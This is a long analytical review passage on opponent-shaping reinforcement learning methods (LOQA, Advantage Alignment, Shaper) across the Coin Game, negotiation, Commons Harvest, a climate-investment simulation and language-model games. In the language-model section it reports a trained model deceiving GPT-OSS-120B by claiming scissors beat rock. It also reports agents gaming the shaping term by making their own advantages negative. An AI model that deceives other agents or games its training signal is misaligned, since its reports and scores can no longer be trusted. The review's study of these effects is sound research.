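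These choices affect how much cooperation the result demonstrates, but they don't explain the gap between the methods. Across the four larger grids, LOQA passed the strong threshold in 11 of 12 runs, while POLA and M-FOS each passed it in none of 12. The choice of seeds is very unlikely to account for a difference that large.

### Were the other methods set up fairly?

The researchers took the settings for POLA and M-FOS from the published code and used them for every grid size. They also kept LOQA's settings from the smallest grid, but raised its batch size from the 512 games used for the league to 2,048 to reduce noise. They don't report trying a similar change for the other two methods.

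The batch size alone may not matter much for POLA, since Zhao and colleagues already used batches of 2,000 games when fitting their opponent model. Other fixed settings could matter more. On average, a coin is 1.5 moves away on the smallest grid and 3.5 on the largest. If the comparison kept M-FOS's usual 16-step episodes, there would have been time for about ten coins per episode on the smallest grid but four or five on the largest.

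M-FOS's results also depend on how it is trained. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* compared reinforcement learning with *evolution strategies*, which try many slightly altered versions of an agent and move towards the ones that score best. Against naive learners in a larger grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS scored 15.5 points per episode with evolution strategies and 7.4 with reinforcement learning. Shaper, a simplified version of M-FOS, scored 22.4. LOQA's comparison therefore doesn't rule out that a meta-game method with a different design or optimiser could work on larger grids.

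The same paper argues that the Coin Game is a poor test of opponent shaping because simple strategies are enough to influence a naive learner. An agent with no memory scored 5.4 points per episode against naive learners, more than Shaper's 4.6. LOQA's medium and strong thresholds are more demanding, since an agent has to treat a cooperative player and a constant defector differently. But a larger grid mainly makes the walk to each coin longer, without adding new ways to cooperate or defect.

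### Cheaper updates or easier discovery?

LOQA could do better on large grids because it completes more updates in the same time, or because each update is better at finding reciprocity.

The number of games matters early in training. A player who moves at random lands on a given square about once every 9 steps on the smallest grid and once every 49 on the largest. In a 50-step game, two random players pick up about 11 coins on the smallest grid and 2 on the largest. To learn reciprocity, the agent needs games in which one player takes a coin and the other later responds. The number of pairs of pick-ups per game falls from about 60 on the smallest grid to about 2 on the largest, so an untrained agent needs roughly 30 times as many games on the largest grid to see the same number of pairs. A method whose updates take little compute can run those games sooner. The difference between grids shrinks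 once the agents have learned to collect coins.

LOQA's updates may also be more informative because they don't rely on an imagined learning step that may be too small to have much effect. The agent replay buffer and the entropy bonus may help too, but Aghajohari and colleagues tested the buffer only on the smallest grid.

Their training curves for all the grid sizes plot scores against elapsed time. Plotting scores against the number of games played, with each method tuned for each grid, would show whether LOQA also learns more from each game.

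### Independent runs

Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce several methods to compare with one of their own, but they couldn't reliably reproduce LOQA or Advantage Alignment in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. LOQA learned the expected policy on one of three seeds with the settings in its paper and on none of three with the settings in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed on all six seeds, three with LOLA's payoffs and three with every payoff raised by 1.5. It had no official code for this game, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it from LOQA's code, and the failure could come from their reconstruction. They left both methods out of their tournaments.

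M-FOS did better in their experiments than in its own paper. In the Coin Game, it scored 71 points against a naive learner, above the 33 needed to pass, and two of three seeds passed. The version trained against itself passed on only one of three seeds. This weaker result is more relevant because LOQA's thresholds test how agents play against each other.

In a later revision, *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also runs LOQA and POLA, but in iterated chicken, which is too small a game to test scaling.

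The failed reproductions cast more doubt on LOQA's reliability than on its speed. If only one run in three succeeded in the Coin Game too, getting a successful LOQA agent would take an average of 45 minutes or 6 hours of training, depending on which of the paper's two times is correct. 45 minutes would still be far below POLA's 8 hours, but 6 hours would leave LOQA little advantage.

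## What does Advantage Alignment learn in a negotiation game?

In the negotiation game, two players repeatedly divide items that they value differently. Advantage Alignment agents learn to leave more of an item to a player who bids modestly on other items and less to a player who bids high on everything. Duque and colleagues trained two standard methods for comparison, and neither learned much of this reciprocity. But two Advantage Alignment agents together gained only about a quarter of what full cooperation would add, and their training was so unstable that the researchers couldn't use the final policies.

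### From bargaining to simultaneous bids

In the original game, as Duque and colleagues describe it, each player knows only their own values for several types of item. The players take turns proposing a division, and either can end the negotiation by accepting the other's proposal. The number of turns is random, and if the turns run out without a deal, both players get nothing. Duque and colleagues made three changes to this game.

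The players' values are public in Advantage Alignment's negotiation game because the method trains a critic on the opponent's rewards. Those rewards depend on the opponent's values, so with private values the method would have had an unfair advantage over PPO. Making the values public means that players no longer have to work out what the other one wants, and they can't bluff about what they want themselves. It also makes greed easy to recognise. A high bid is reasonable from a player who values the item and greedy from one who doesn't, but an opponent who can't see the values can't tell which it is.

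Each player now makes one proposal, at the same time as the other. This removes counter-offers, gradual concessions and the option of rejecting a bad deal. A player who dislikes the other's proposal can only respond in the next round.

The new version also produces a payoff in every round, and two players who bid as high as possible still earn 60 per cent of what two full cooperators would. In the original game, the risk of ending up with nothing gives both players a reason to compromise.

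The game is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with degrees of cooperation than to bargaining. It does test continuous actions, which Advantage Alignment can handle because the method doesn't need to sum over every possible bid.

### The payoff rule

Each player bids a number between 0 and 5 for each item. If the agent bids $m$, the opponent bids $n$ and the agent values the item at $v$, the agent receives

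$$r^1=\frac{m\,v}{\max(5,\;m+n)}.$$

When the bids add up to more than 5, the players split the item in proportion to their bids. When they add up to less, part of the item goes to nobody. Without the 5 in the formula, two bids of 1 would have the same result as two bids of 5.

In the experiments, one player values each item at 5 and the other values it at 1. A cooperator bids 5 for the items it values more and 1 for the others, while a defector bids 5 for everything. The table shows the agent's payoff for one item it values at 5 and one it values at 1.

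| | Item worth 5 to the agent | Item worth 1 to the agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent defects, opponent cooperates | 4.17 | 0.50 | 2.33 |
| Both cooperate | 4.17 | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| Both defect | 2.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Agent cooperates, opponent defects | 2.50 | 0.17 | 1.33 |

For example, when both cooperate, the agent bids 5 for the item it values and the opponent bids 1, so the agent gets 5 × 5 / 6 = 4.17.

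These averages form a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 0.17 per item and lowers the other player's by 0.83, whatever the other does. The harm is five times the gain, compared with twice in the earlier sections' prisoner's dilemma. A player who copies the other's last move can therefore deter defection at any discount factor above 1/5, instead of 1/2, so in that respect cooperation is easier to sustain in this game.

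However, the network needs some memory to recognise a defection. In each round, it receives five numbers for each of three items: whether the item is available, both players' values for it and both players' previous bids. If the values have changed since the last round, the network has to remember the old ones to tell whether a high bid was greedy.

### The scale of the reported scores

Duque and colleagues report that, against Always Defect, Always Cooperate averages 0.25 and Always Defect averages 0.30. The table above gives 1.33 and 1.50 for the same matches. Dividing by 5, the highest value a player can place on an item, converts 1.50 to the reported 0.30, but converts 1.33 to 0.27 rather than 0.25.

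The remaining difference disappears if Always Cooperate bids 0 for the items it values less. The paper says it bids 1, but bids of 0 reproduce all four benchmark scores in the league chart.

| | Cooperators bid 1, divided by 5 | Cooperators bid 0, divided by 5 | League chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent defects, opponent cooperates | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Both cooperate | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both defect | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
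| Agent cooperates, opponent defects | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scores are therefore almost certainly average payoffs per item divided by 5, and the cooperator in the league was more generous than the paper describes. The harm from defecting is still five times the gain.

On this scale, a player gains only 0.05 a round by defecting. If training used the same scale, these small rewards would help explain why the alignment weight was ten times as large in this game as in the prisoner's dilemma.

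### League results

The league included PPO agents trained on their own reward and PPO agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards. Duque and colleagues ran ten seeds of each method against ten seeds of every other method.

| Agent | Against itself | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect | Always Cooperate's score against it | Always Defect's score against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
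| PPO | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| PPO, summed rewards | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Advantage Alignment | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

(The chart lists each match twice, and the two entries sometimes differ by 0.01.)

PPO learned to bid high for everything, and it scores almost the same as Always Defect. PPO with summed rewards cooperates to some extent, but it keeps cooperating even when the other player defects. When the two play each other, ordinary PPO scores 0.40 and PPO with summed rewards scores 0.27.

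The two right-hand columns contain the best evidence for opponent shaping. Against Advantage Alignment, Always Cooperate scores 0.39 and Always Defect 0.34, so an opponent does better by cooperating, whereas against both PPO agents it does better by defecting. Opponent shaping is supposed to change which behaviour benefits the opponent more, and here it does so for opponents that played no part in the agent's training.

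The paper's claim that Advantage Alignment "solves the social dilemma" is too strong, though. Two Advantage Alignment agents score 0.35 each, a quarter of the way from mutual defection at 0.30 to full cooperation at 0.50. Duque and colleagues wrote in the first version's chart caption that the method "largely solves" the game, but they removed that sentence from the later version.

The Advantage Alignment paper also describes its agents as non-exploitable by Always Defect. The agents lose less to Always Defect than Always Cooperate does, but Always Defect scores 0.34 against them, more than the 0.30 it scores against itself. PPO also scores 0.34 against them.

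Advantage Alignment outperforms two versions of PPO in this league, but the league doesn't include LOQA, POLA, M-FOS or any other opponent shaping method. The evaluation also didn't include a search for a best response to Advantage Alignment, like the one that exposed weaknesses in the POLA agents in the Coin Game.

### How much do the agents reciprocate?

The scores also show what share each agent takes of the items its opponent values more. Both fixed strategies always bid 5 for those items, so the agent's share depends only on its own bid. It gets half if it bids 5 and nothing if it bids 0.

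Always Cooperate earns nothing from the items it values less, because it bids 0 for them. If Advantage Alignment takes a share $s$ of the other items, Always Cooperate scores $(1-s)/2$, so a score of 0.39 means that Advantage Alignment took 22 per cent of those items. Against Always Defect, we can calculate the share similarly from both players' scores.

| Agent | Share taken from Always Cooperate | Share taken from Always Defect |
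|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50% | 50% |
| PPO, summed rewards | 24% | 29% |
| Advantage Alignment | 22% | 43% |

These estimates come from the chart's rounded scores, so they could be off by a point or two. Advantage Alignment takes about twice as much from a defector as from a cooperator, while PPO with summed rewards takes nearly the same amount from both. Perfect reciprocity would mean taking close to 0 per cent from a cooperator and close to 50 per cent from a defector.

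The averages may combine runs in which agents learned strong reciprocity with runs in which they learned none. But the two shares would be equal if agents had ignored their opponents' behaviour in every run. They differ, so agents learned reciprocity in at least some runs.

Advantage Alignment also leaves some value unclaimed. Against Always Cooperate, it has no competition for the items it values more, so a bid of 5 would win the whole item. Its score of 0.44 implies an average bid of about 4.2. Bidding 0.8 too low reduces its score by about 0.08 without benefiting the other agent. PPO with summed rewards falls short by a similar amount, so the shaping term probably isn't the cause.

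### A game that starts with defection

The paper shows the first five rounds of two games, one between two Advantage Alignment agents and one between two PPO agents. The PPO agents bid 5 for everything. The Advantage Alignment agents defect at first and gradually start to cooperate, with most bids close to either 5 or 1. Over the five rounds, they make about eight low bids between them, while a fully cooperative pair would make fifteen, one for each item.

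An agent that opens with a defection loses little if it meets a defector, and can cooperate later if the opponent does. Two cynic tit-for-tat players, which open with a defection and then copy each other's last move, would keep defecting, so at least one of these agents must sometimes lower its bid before the other does.

The slow start can't explain the low average of 0.35. Agents that cooperated fully after the opening would average that little only if they had defected for the first 12 of 16 rounds. (The chart's caption gives the game length as 16 rounds, but the training settings list 50, in which case the opening would matter even less.) Either cooperation remains partial throughout the game, or some pairs of agents hardly cooperate at all.

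### Unstable training and the choice of checkpoint

Training in this game was unstable, so for the league Duque and colleagues picked the *checkpoint*, or saved version, with the best return during training instead of using the agents from the end of each run. They aren't certain what causes the instability, but they saw it when the agent's bids concentrated near the maximum of 5.

The cause may be how the network produces bids. It converts a randomly drawn number $z$ into a bid of $2.5\,(1+\tanh z)$. To make a bid more or less likely, the program has to compute its probability, which can require converting the bid back into $z$. A bid of 4.99 corresponds to $z\approx3.1$ and a bid of 4.999 to $z\approx4.3$, while a bid of exactly 5 would require an infinite $z$. Tiny rounding errors near 5 can therefore change the result a great deal. Duque and colleagues limited the values in this step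 to make it more stable, but the problem remained.

A cooperator also bids 5 for the items it values, and it should bid close to 0 for the others, where the conversion has the same problem. Any good policy in this game therefore needs bids near one of the limits, which may be why the agents' bids for uncontested items averaged only about 4.2.

Choosing the best checkpoint doesn't invalidate the league results, because anyone training such an agent could use the same rule. But the results show only that training reaches a reciprocating policy at some point, not that it stays there. The league doesn't include the final agents, so it's unclear how much reciprocity they lost.

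The selection rule may also inflate some scores more than others. The settings list self-play, so the return used to pick a checkpoint probably came from games between copies of the agent. Picking the highest return would then favour checkpoints that cooperate with themselves, but not necessarily ones that retaliate against defectors. The score of 0.35 would therefore be higher than a typical checkpoint's, while the results against Always Defect would be inflated less.

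The paper doesn't make clear whether the PPO agents received the same treatment. This would hardly matter for ordinary PPO, which plays like Always Defect, but it could matter for PPO with summed rewards, whose score against itself is within 0.01 of Advantage Alignment's.

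## Does Advantage Alignment work with many players, images and language models?

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment did better than the comparison methods in a seven-player game played from images and in a simulation of companies and investors. Language models trained with it also learned to reciprocate in three two-player games. Only the language-model study removes the shaping term while keeping the rest of the training the same, and the gains then disappear. In the seven-player game, the shaping term probably explains much of the gain, but the reported score comes from the best of ten runs. In the investment simulation, the methods also differed in how they were trained, so the cause of the improvement is harder to identify.

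### Seven players and six patches of apples

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes Commons Harvest Open as a game in which seven players pick apples from four large patches and two small ones. Each apple earns 1 point. A picked apple is more likely to grow back when other apples remain nearby. If none remain, it never grows back, so greedy players can permanently destroy a patch.

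Suppose, for illustration, that leaving one apple on a bush leads to three more growing there later. A player who leaves it gives up 1 point. If all seven players pick equally from that bush, the player gets back only 3/7 of a point, so it loses points by leaving the apple. If the player has the bush to itself, it gets back all 3 points.

The game belongs to Melting Pot, a collection of more than 50 multi-agent games for testing how agents cope with unfamiliar players. As Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) explain in *Melting Pot 2.0*, an agent normally sees a colour image of 88 by 88 pixels, which covers nine rows of squares ahead of it, one row behind it and five columns to each side. An agent therefore can't see most of what the other players take.

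Duque and colleagues used the proximal version of Advantage Alignment. An image-processing network passes each frame to a transformer, which combines the most recent frames (30 according to the main text, 15 according to the appendix). In each training game, five players use the current policy and two use older versions from the agent replay buffer, but the program learns only from the first five. The experiments took 24 hours on one L40S graphics processor.

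The test has a similar mix of players. Five copies of the trained agent play with two greedy players that took no part in its training, and the score is the average return of the five copies only.

### What the score of 1.63 means

On Melting Pot's scoring scale, 0 is the return of an agent that moves at random, and 1 is supposed to be the return of an *exploiter*, a selfish agent trained directly in the test scenario. Commons Harvest Open has two test scenarios.

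| Agent | Scenario 0 | Scenario 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| PPO | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PPO, summed rewards | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Actor-critic baseline | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Actor-critic baseline, shared rewards | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| V-MPO | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| OPRE | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| OPRE, shared rewards | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
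| Exploiter | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

(V-MPO is a general reinforcement learning algorithm, and OPRE is one designed for games with several players.)

A score above 1 is possible because five copies of a selfish agent compete for the same apples. But the exploiter's own score should be exactly 1, and the table gives 0.83, so the top of the scale must come from another agent or run. This discrepancy doesn't affect comparisons between rows. Advantage Alignment improves on the random agent's score by about 1.7 times as much as PPO does.

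PPO is the fairest comparison, because Duque and colleagues ran it themselves, presumably with the same network. The Melting Pot baselines use an older type of recurrent network, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that they didn't tune these baselines carefully. PPO scores only 0.11 more than the selfish actor-critic baseline, so a better network and algorithm seem to account for little of the 1.63.

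PPO with summed rewards is a weaker comparison than it seems. PPO's score fell from 0.94 to 0.39 when it used summed rewards, which suggests a problem with training rather than a general weakness of shared rewards. Sharing rewards improved the actor-critic baseline from 0.83 to 0.94, and Agapiou and colleagues also found that agents with shared rewards performed best in this game.

The 1.63 is the score of the best agent out of ten runs, evaluated 100 times, following the rules of a Melting Pot contest. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of about 0.45 between runs, the best of ten would therefore average about 1.63 even if a typical Advantage Alignment run only matched PPO's 0.94. That would be a wide spread, but Duque and colleagues don't report the average run, so we can't rule it out.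 If they also picked the best of ten PPO runs, the selection would have raised both scores.

The test scenarios may also have influenced the choice of alignment weight, since the paper compares how well policies trained with different weights performed in them. Agapiou and colleagues avoided using test scores to tune their baselines.

### Greedy, guarding and rotating agents

Duque and colleagues trained agents with alignment weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, using ten runs for each. At 0.5, agents in most runs learned to eat apples as fast as possible. At 1, the agents learned to guard a bush, zapping players who came close and picking its apples with moderate restraint. At 2, agents in most runs learned to move along fixed paths and eat only some of the apples on each bush. This strategy gave the highest joint return, but greedy players could exploit it, and it did poorly in the test. The agent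 that scored 1.63 used the guarding strategy.

The paper describes no difference between these runs except the weight of the shaping term, so they are better evidence for the term's effect than the comparison with the Melting Pot baselines. Changing the weight changed what the agents learned, while the network and the mix of opponents stayed the same.

Guarding works differently from tit-for-tat. Once a player controls a bush, leaving apples on it is in that player's own interest, as in the example above. Guarding also requires little memory, because the player only has to notice an intruder, whereas tit-for-tat would require it to remember who took too much. Guarding therefore suits agents with a narrow view and a short memory, as well as the many-player formula, which adds up an agent's gains and losses without recording who caused them.

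It is less obvious why the largest weight produced agents that greedy players could exploit, since a larger weight should strengthen retaliation as well as kindness. One possible explanation is the bias from lagging critics, which the alignment weight multiplies. Rewards in Commons Harvest are never negative, so a new critic that predicts values near zero would underestimate the returns. The agent would then favour actions that help the other players, however they have behaved. Duque and colleagues don't test this explanation.

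### Companies and investors under climate risk

In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque and colleagues apply the method to InvestESG, an existing simulation of an economy over 100 years. By default it has five companies and three investors. Each year, every investor chooses which companies to fund, and every company chooses what share $u$ of its capital to spend on slowing climate change. After the investors have moved their money, a company with capital $K$ ends the year with

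$$K'=(1-u)(1+g)(1-XL)\,K,$$

where $g$ is the growth rate in a year without disasters, $X$ is the number of climate events that year and $L$ is the fraction of capital that the company loses per event. There are three kinds of event: extreme heat, heavy rain and drought. Each has its own probability in year $t$,

$$P_t=P_0+\frac{\mu t}{1+\lambda U_t},$$

where $U_t$ is the total that all companies have spent on mitigation so far. The risk rises over time, and $\lambda$ determines how much the spending slows the rise.

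A company pays for its own mitigation, but the lower risk benefits every company. Suppose one of five equal companies spends 1 unit on mitigation, which saves each company $s$ units. The company that spends gains if $s$ is above 1, while the group gains if $s$ is above 1/5, so there is a dilemma when $s$ is between 1/5 and 1. Duque and colleagues prove a more general version of this for a simplified simulation in which investors never move their money and no company has previously spent anything on mitigation. If $\lambda$ is very small, mitigation benefits nobody, and if it is large enough, selfish companies start to mitigate too. Somewhere in between, mitigation benefits the group but not the individual company.

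The proof doesn't establish where the full simulation falls, so Duque and colleagues tested this with PPO agents. They gave investors an extra reward for funding companies with good environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. With the original $\lambda$, even a reward so large that investors practically ignored their profits made hardly any difference to total wealth or mitigation. They then multiplied $\lambda$ by 50, 70 and 100, and chose 70 because it showed the differences between the incentives most clearly.

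This choice limits how far the results apply to real climate policy. The original simulation assumes that keeping warming to 1.5°C takes 2.3 trillion dollars a year. With mitigation 70 times as effective, about 33 billion dollars a year would be enough.

### Why did the PPO companies earn less?

In the modified simulation, Advantage Alignment agents produced more total wealth than every group of PPO agents, including those with ESG rewards. They spent the least on mitigation but ended with the same climate risk. The paper plots these results as training curves and doesn't give the size of the gain in its text. Advantage Alignment companies spent money on mitigation only when the climate risk peaked, while PPO companies without ESG rewards spent erratically throughout. Investment was also spread more evenly across the Advantage Alignment companies.

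The PPO companies spent too much on mitigation, which is strange for a social dilemma, where selfish companies should spend too little and leave mitigation to the others. The formula for $P_t$ depends on total spending, so two groups that spend different amounts can end with the same risk only if both have brought it close to its minimum (a 0.48 chance of at least one event in the final year). The PPO companies' extra spending therefore barely reduced the risk. Their main problem seems to have been waste and poor timing, although the wealth gains from ESG rewards suggest that some conflict of interest remained.

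In another experiment, Duque and colleagues increased the number of agents while keeping the initial capital the same, and trained PPO agents on the sum of everyone's rewards. These agents failed to find the best joint policy once there were more than two companies and two investors. A version with a critic that sees the whole economy also failed. Advantage Alignment kept finding a good solution with up to ten agents. No dilemma remains when everyone shares the rewards, so this comparison also shows that Advantage Alignment made the learning problem easier to solve.

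Training on summed rewards worked badly in the default economy of five companies and three investors. This weakens Duque and colleagues' idea that Advantage Alignment succeeds because lagging critics initially make it resemble such training, since that resemblance can't explain the success by itself.

The paper says that its Advantage Alignment set-up differs from PPO in two ways: the shaping term and self-play, in which all companies share one network and all investors share another. Self-play could by itself explain why investment was so evenly spread, because companies with the same network behave alike in the same situation. The settings also show a third difference, with PPO making four passes over each batch of data and Advantage Alignment making one. Self-play alone doesn't explain the higher wealth, since Duque and colleagues found that it made PPO worse. Setting the alignment weight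 to zero in the Advantage Alignment set-up would have isolated the shaping term, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

The study also measures only how well groups do when they have trained together. It doesn't test the trained companies against greedy newcomers, so it doesn't show whether these agents resist exploitation.

### Three games for language models

Unlike the small networks in the other experiments, language models start with some knowledge of human social norms. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first released in November 2025 by researchers from the same group, tests whether this knowledge keeps the models from becoming selfish during reinforcement learning. The experiments use three two-player games of ten rounds each.

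The first is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The prompt calls the actions A and B and never names the game, so that the models can't just recall a known strategy. The second, Split No-Comm, is a text version of the negotiation game from the previous section, with hats, books and balls that are each worth 1 or 10 to a player.

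In the third game, Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message before both propose a split, and the game reveals the hands and proposals after the round. The game brings back the private values and the chance to bluff that Duque and colleagues had removed from their negotiation game. Training still uses both players' rewards, but during play the model receives only its own hand and the conversation.

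Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the models truthfully told each other their hands and then claimed all the coins.

### Advantages without a critic

Critics often work poorly for language models, so the researchers estimated advantages by comparing games. They played $K$ full games from the same random seed, which gives every game in the group the same hands or item values. A player's advantage at round $t$ of game $k$ is its discounted return from that round onwards, minus the average for the other games in the group:

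$$A_t^{(k)}=G_t^{(k)}-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\ne k}G_t^{(m)}.$$

The researchers put these estimates into the printed Advantage Alignment formula.

This estimate has a side effect, because it compares games that may have developed very differently. Suppose that a group contains two prisoner's dilemma games, one in which both players always cooperate and one in which both always defect. If the players were certain to continue like this, the exact advantages would be zero. The group estimate instead gives both players a negative advantage in every round of the defecting game. With the study's settings, the ordinary part of the update in the last round is −0.40 and the shaping part is +1.62, because it multiplies two negative numbers. The update therefore makes the last defection more likely, and the same happens in every round after the first. (This is a calculation for illustration, not a result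 from the study.)

The side effect strengthens retaliation, but it can also make mutual defection harder to escape. The researchers observed a problem consistent with this. When the alignment weight was too large, agents increased the shaping term by making their own advantages negative. They chose the smallest weight that reliably kept training away from greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

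### Results with cooperators and greedy players

The main experiments trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, eight times in each game. Training changed only a small set of added weights, so storing earlier versions of the agent as opponents took little space. The table gives average rewards per round, with the first-named player's reward first.

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
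|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and a cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and a greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Greedy player and itself | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and a greedy player | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

In Split No-Comm, the cooperator and greedy player follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators are models trained on summed rewards, and the greedy players are models trained on their own reward.

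Against Advantage Alignment agents, a cooperator earns more than a greedy player in both games, so the agents reward cooperation. When two of these agents play each other, they get about 60 per cent of the gain from full cooperation over mutual greed, compared with a quarter in the original negotiation game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate with copies of themselves and with cooperators, and lose only the first round to a player that always defects.

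In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which lowers these averages. If those runs played exactly like the greedy players in the table, the other six averaged about 119 with themselves in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, or roughly four fifths of the possible gain. On the same assumption, when the six runs played against cooperators in Trust-and-Split, both sides would have averaged about 43, so the two greedy runs could explain the whole gap between the agents' and cooperators' scores in the table. In Split No-Comm, the six runs would still have exploited cooperators, scoring about 131 to their 114.

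The researchers also trained a new model to earn as much as possible against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split, and it learned to cooperate. When the fixed opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the new model began exploiting it after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Training a new model against a fixed agent, like the search in the Coin Game, is a stronger test than a match against a constant defector, but the new model may still have missed some of the Advantage Alignment agent's weaknesses.

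Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma, but it didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

### Training with the shaping term switched off

The researchers removed one component at a time and ran each version three times. The table shows the average reward when an agent plays itself.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
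|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No shaping term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| No agent replay buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No grouping by random seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

Without the shaping term, every run became greedy, although the model, the buffer and the way of estimating advantages stayed the same. Cooperation therefore required the shaping term in all three games, but Split No-Comm also needed the buffer and Trust-and-Split also needed the grouping. Training took about 6, 12 and 48 hours per run in the three games on one H100 graphics processor, with or without the shaping term.

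The failed runs may have an engineering cause. In those runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its own text while playing diverged from the ones used to compute the updates. The updates got worse, and the model stopped following the required output format.

The cooperative results come only from Qwen-2.5. The researchers also trained Olmo3 7B on Trust-and-Split, but all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. They had used the settings chosen for Qwen without tuning them for Olmo3, so the method may still work with that model. The study also covers only two players at a time, so no experiment has yet combined language models with the many-player version of Advantage Alignment that learned to guard bushes in Commons Harvest.

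## Which opponents can these methods influence, and where do they fail?

LOQA, Advantage Alignment and Best Response Shaping can influence an opponent that changes its behaviour when the rewards for its actions change. They can't influence one that ignores those rewards, and they can misjudge one with a goal the agent doesn't know about. The LOQA and Advantage Alignment papers test their finished agents only against frozen policies, so their results show reciprocal play, but not that an agent steered an opponent that was still learning. Shaper and ShapeLLM, a version of the same idea for language models, did steer learning opponents, and in several games this left the learner worse off.

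### What each method takes for granted

| Method | Assumption about the opponent | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Best Response Shaping | It plays roughly the best response to the agent's current policy | An agent that does well against a best response gives any rational opponent a reason to cooperate |
| LOQA | It follows a softmax over Q-values that the agent can access | Soft Actor-Critic uses a similar rule, and the agent can estimate the Q-values itself |
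| Advantage Alignment | It learns to maximise its return and follows the softmax | An opponent that wants a higher return has to react when its actions earn something different |

All three also rely on self-play to some extent. A copy of the agent, even an old one from the agent replay buffer, has the same architecture, learning rule and rewards as the agent, so it is unusually easy to predict.

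The LOQA paper lists its softmax model of the opponent as its main limitation and says the method can't shape players that don't act on an internal Q-function. This condition is too strict, because the softmax only has to get the direction of the opponent's learning right. The opponent must also react when the agent changes its policy, and a frozen network could fail to do so even if it currently matches the softmax perfectly.

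### Opponents that don't respond

An opponent with a fixed policy can still react within a game. A tit-for-tat script, for example, retaliates one round after a defection, and the ordinary policy gradient accounts for this because the retaliation lowers the agent's later rewards. The shaping term instead represents a change in the opponent's policy itself. LOQA and Advantage Alignment calculate that change from a softmax model of the opponent, and neither method includes a test of whether the change happens.

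A calculation for the toy prisoner's dilemma (not from the papers) shows how much the agent can lose this way. Suppose an Advantage Alignment agent trains against an opponent that flips a coin every round, with $\beta=2$, $\gamma=0.96$ and the weighting derived earlier. If the agent cooperates rather than defecting, it loses 1 point and the opponent gains 2. The shaping term multiplies the opponent's gain by $\beta$ and by the agent's past total, which averages 1 after the opponent has cooperated. The shaping term for cooperating is therefore $2\times1\times2=4$, which exceeds the 1 point lost. As the agent starts to reciprocate, the past total falls to about 0.5, but the shaping term is still larger than the loss.

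The agent ends up playing tit-for-tat against an opponent that chooses its moves by coin flip. It averages −1.5 a round, while always defecting would have earned it −1. Tit-for-tat loses almost nothing against an opponent that always defects, because retaliating then means defecting, which is also the selfish choice.

Shaper can adapt when an opponent stops learning. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* reports a prisoner's dilemma test in which the opponent stopped learning after two episodes, which never happened in Shaper's training. Shaper's memory carries over between episodes, and it adapted by defecting against opponents that had frozen while cooperating and settling into mutual defection with those that had frozen while defecting. It averaged −0.8 a round, compared with −1.25 for a version without that memory. LOQA and Advantage Alignment agents keep a memory of at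 most the current episode, so they have no record of whether an opponent is changing between episodes.

### Opponents with other motives

LOQA and Advantage Alignment both need the opponent's rewards. An agent could replace the opponent's Q-function with its own estimate, as Aghajohari and colleagues suggest, but it would still need to observe the opponent's rewards to fit that estimate. In a laboratory game the rules specify these rewards, but elsewhere the agent would have to infer them from the opponent's behaviour, which neither paper tests.

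Misjudging the scale of the opponent's rewards does little harm. If the agent estimates them at twice their true size, Advantage Alignment's shaping term doubles, just as it would if the alignment weight were doubled. An error about what the opponent values is worse. In the negotiation game, an agent that mistook an opponent that values books for one that values hats would leave it more hats as a reward and take more of them as a punishment, but neither would change the opponent's actual reward much.

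Some opponents can't be won over at all. Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cares only about finishing ahead, so that its real reward is its own score minus the agent's. Defecting gains it 1 point and costs the agent 2, which improves the difference by 3. Retaliation in the next round worsens the difference by 3 as well, but one step later. The opponent's total gain from a defection is

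$$3-3\gamma(p-q),$$

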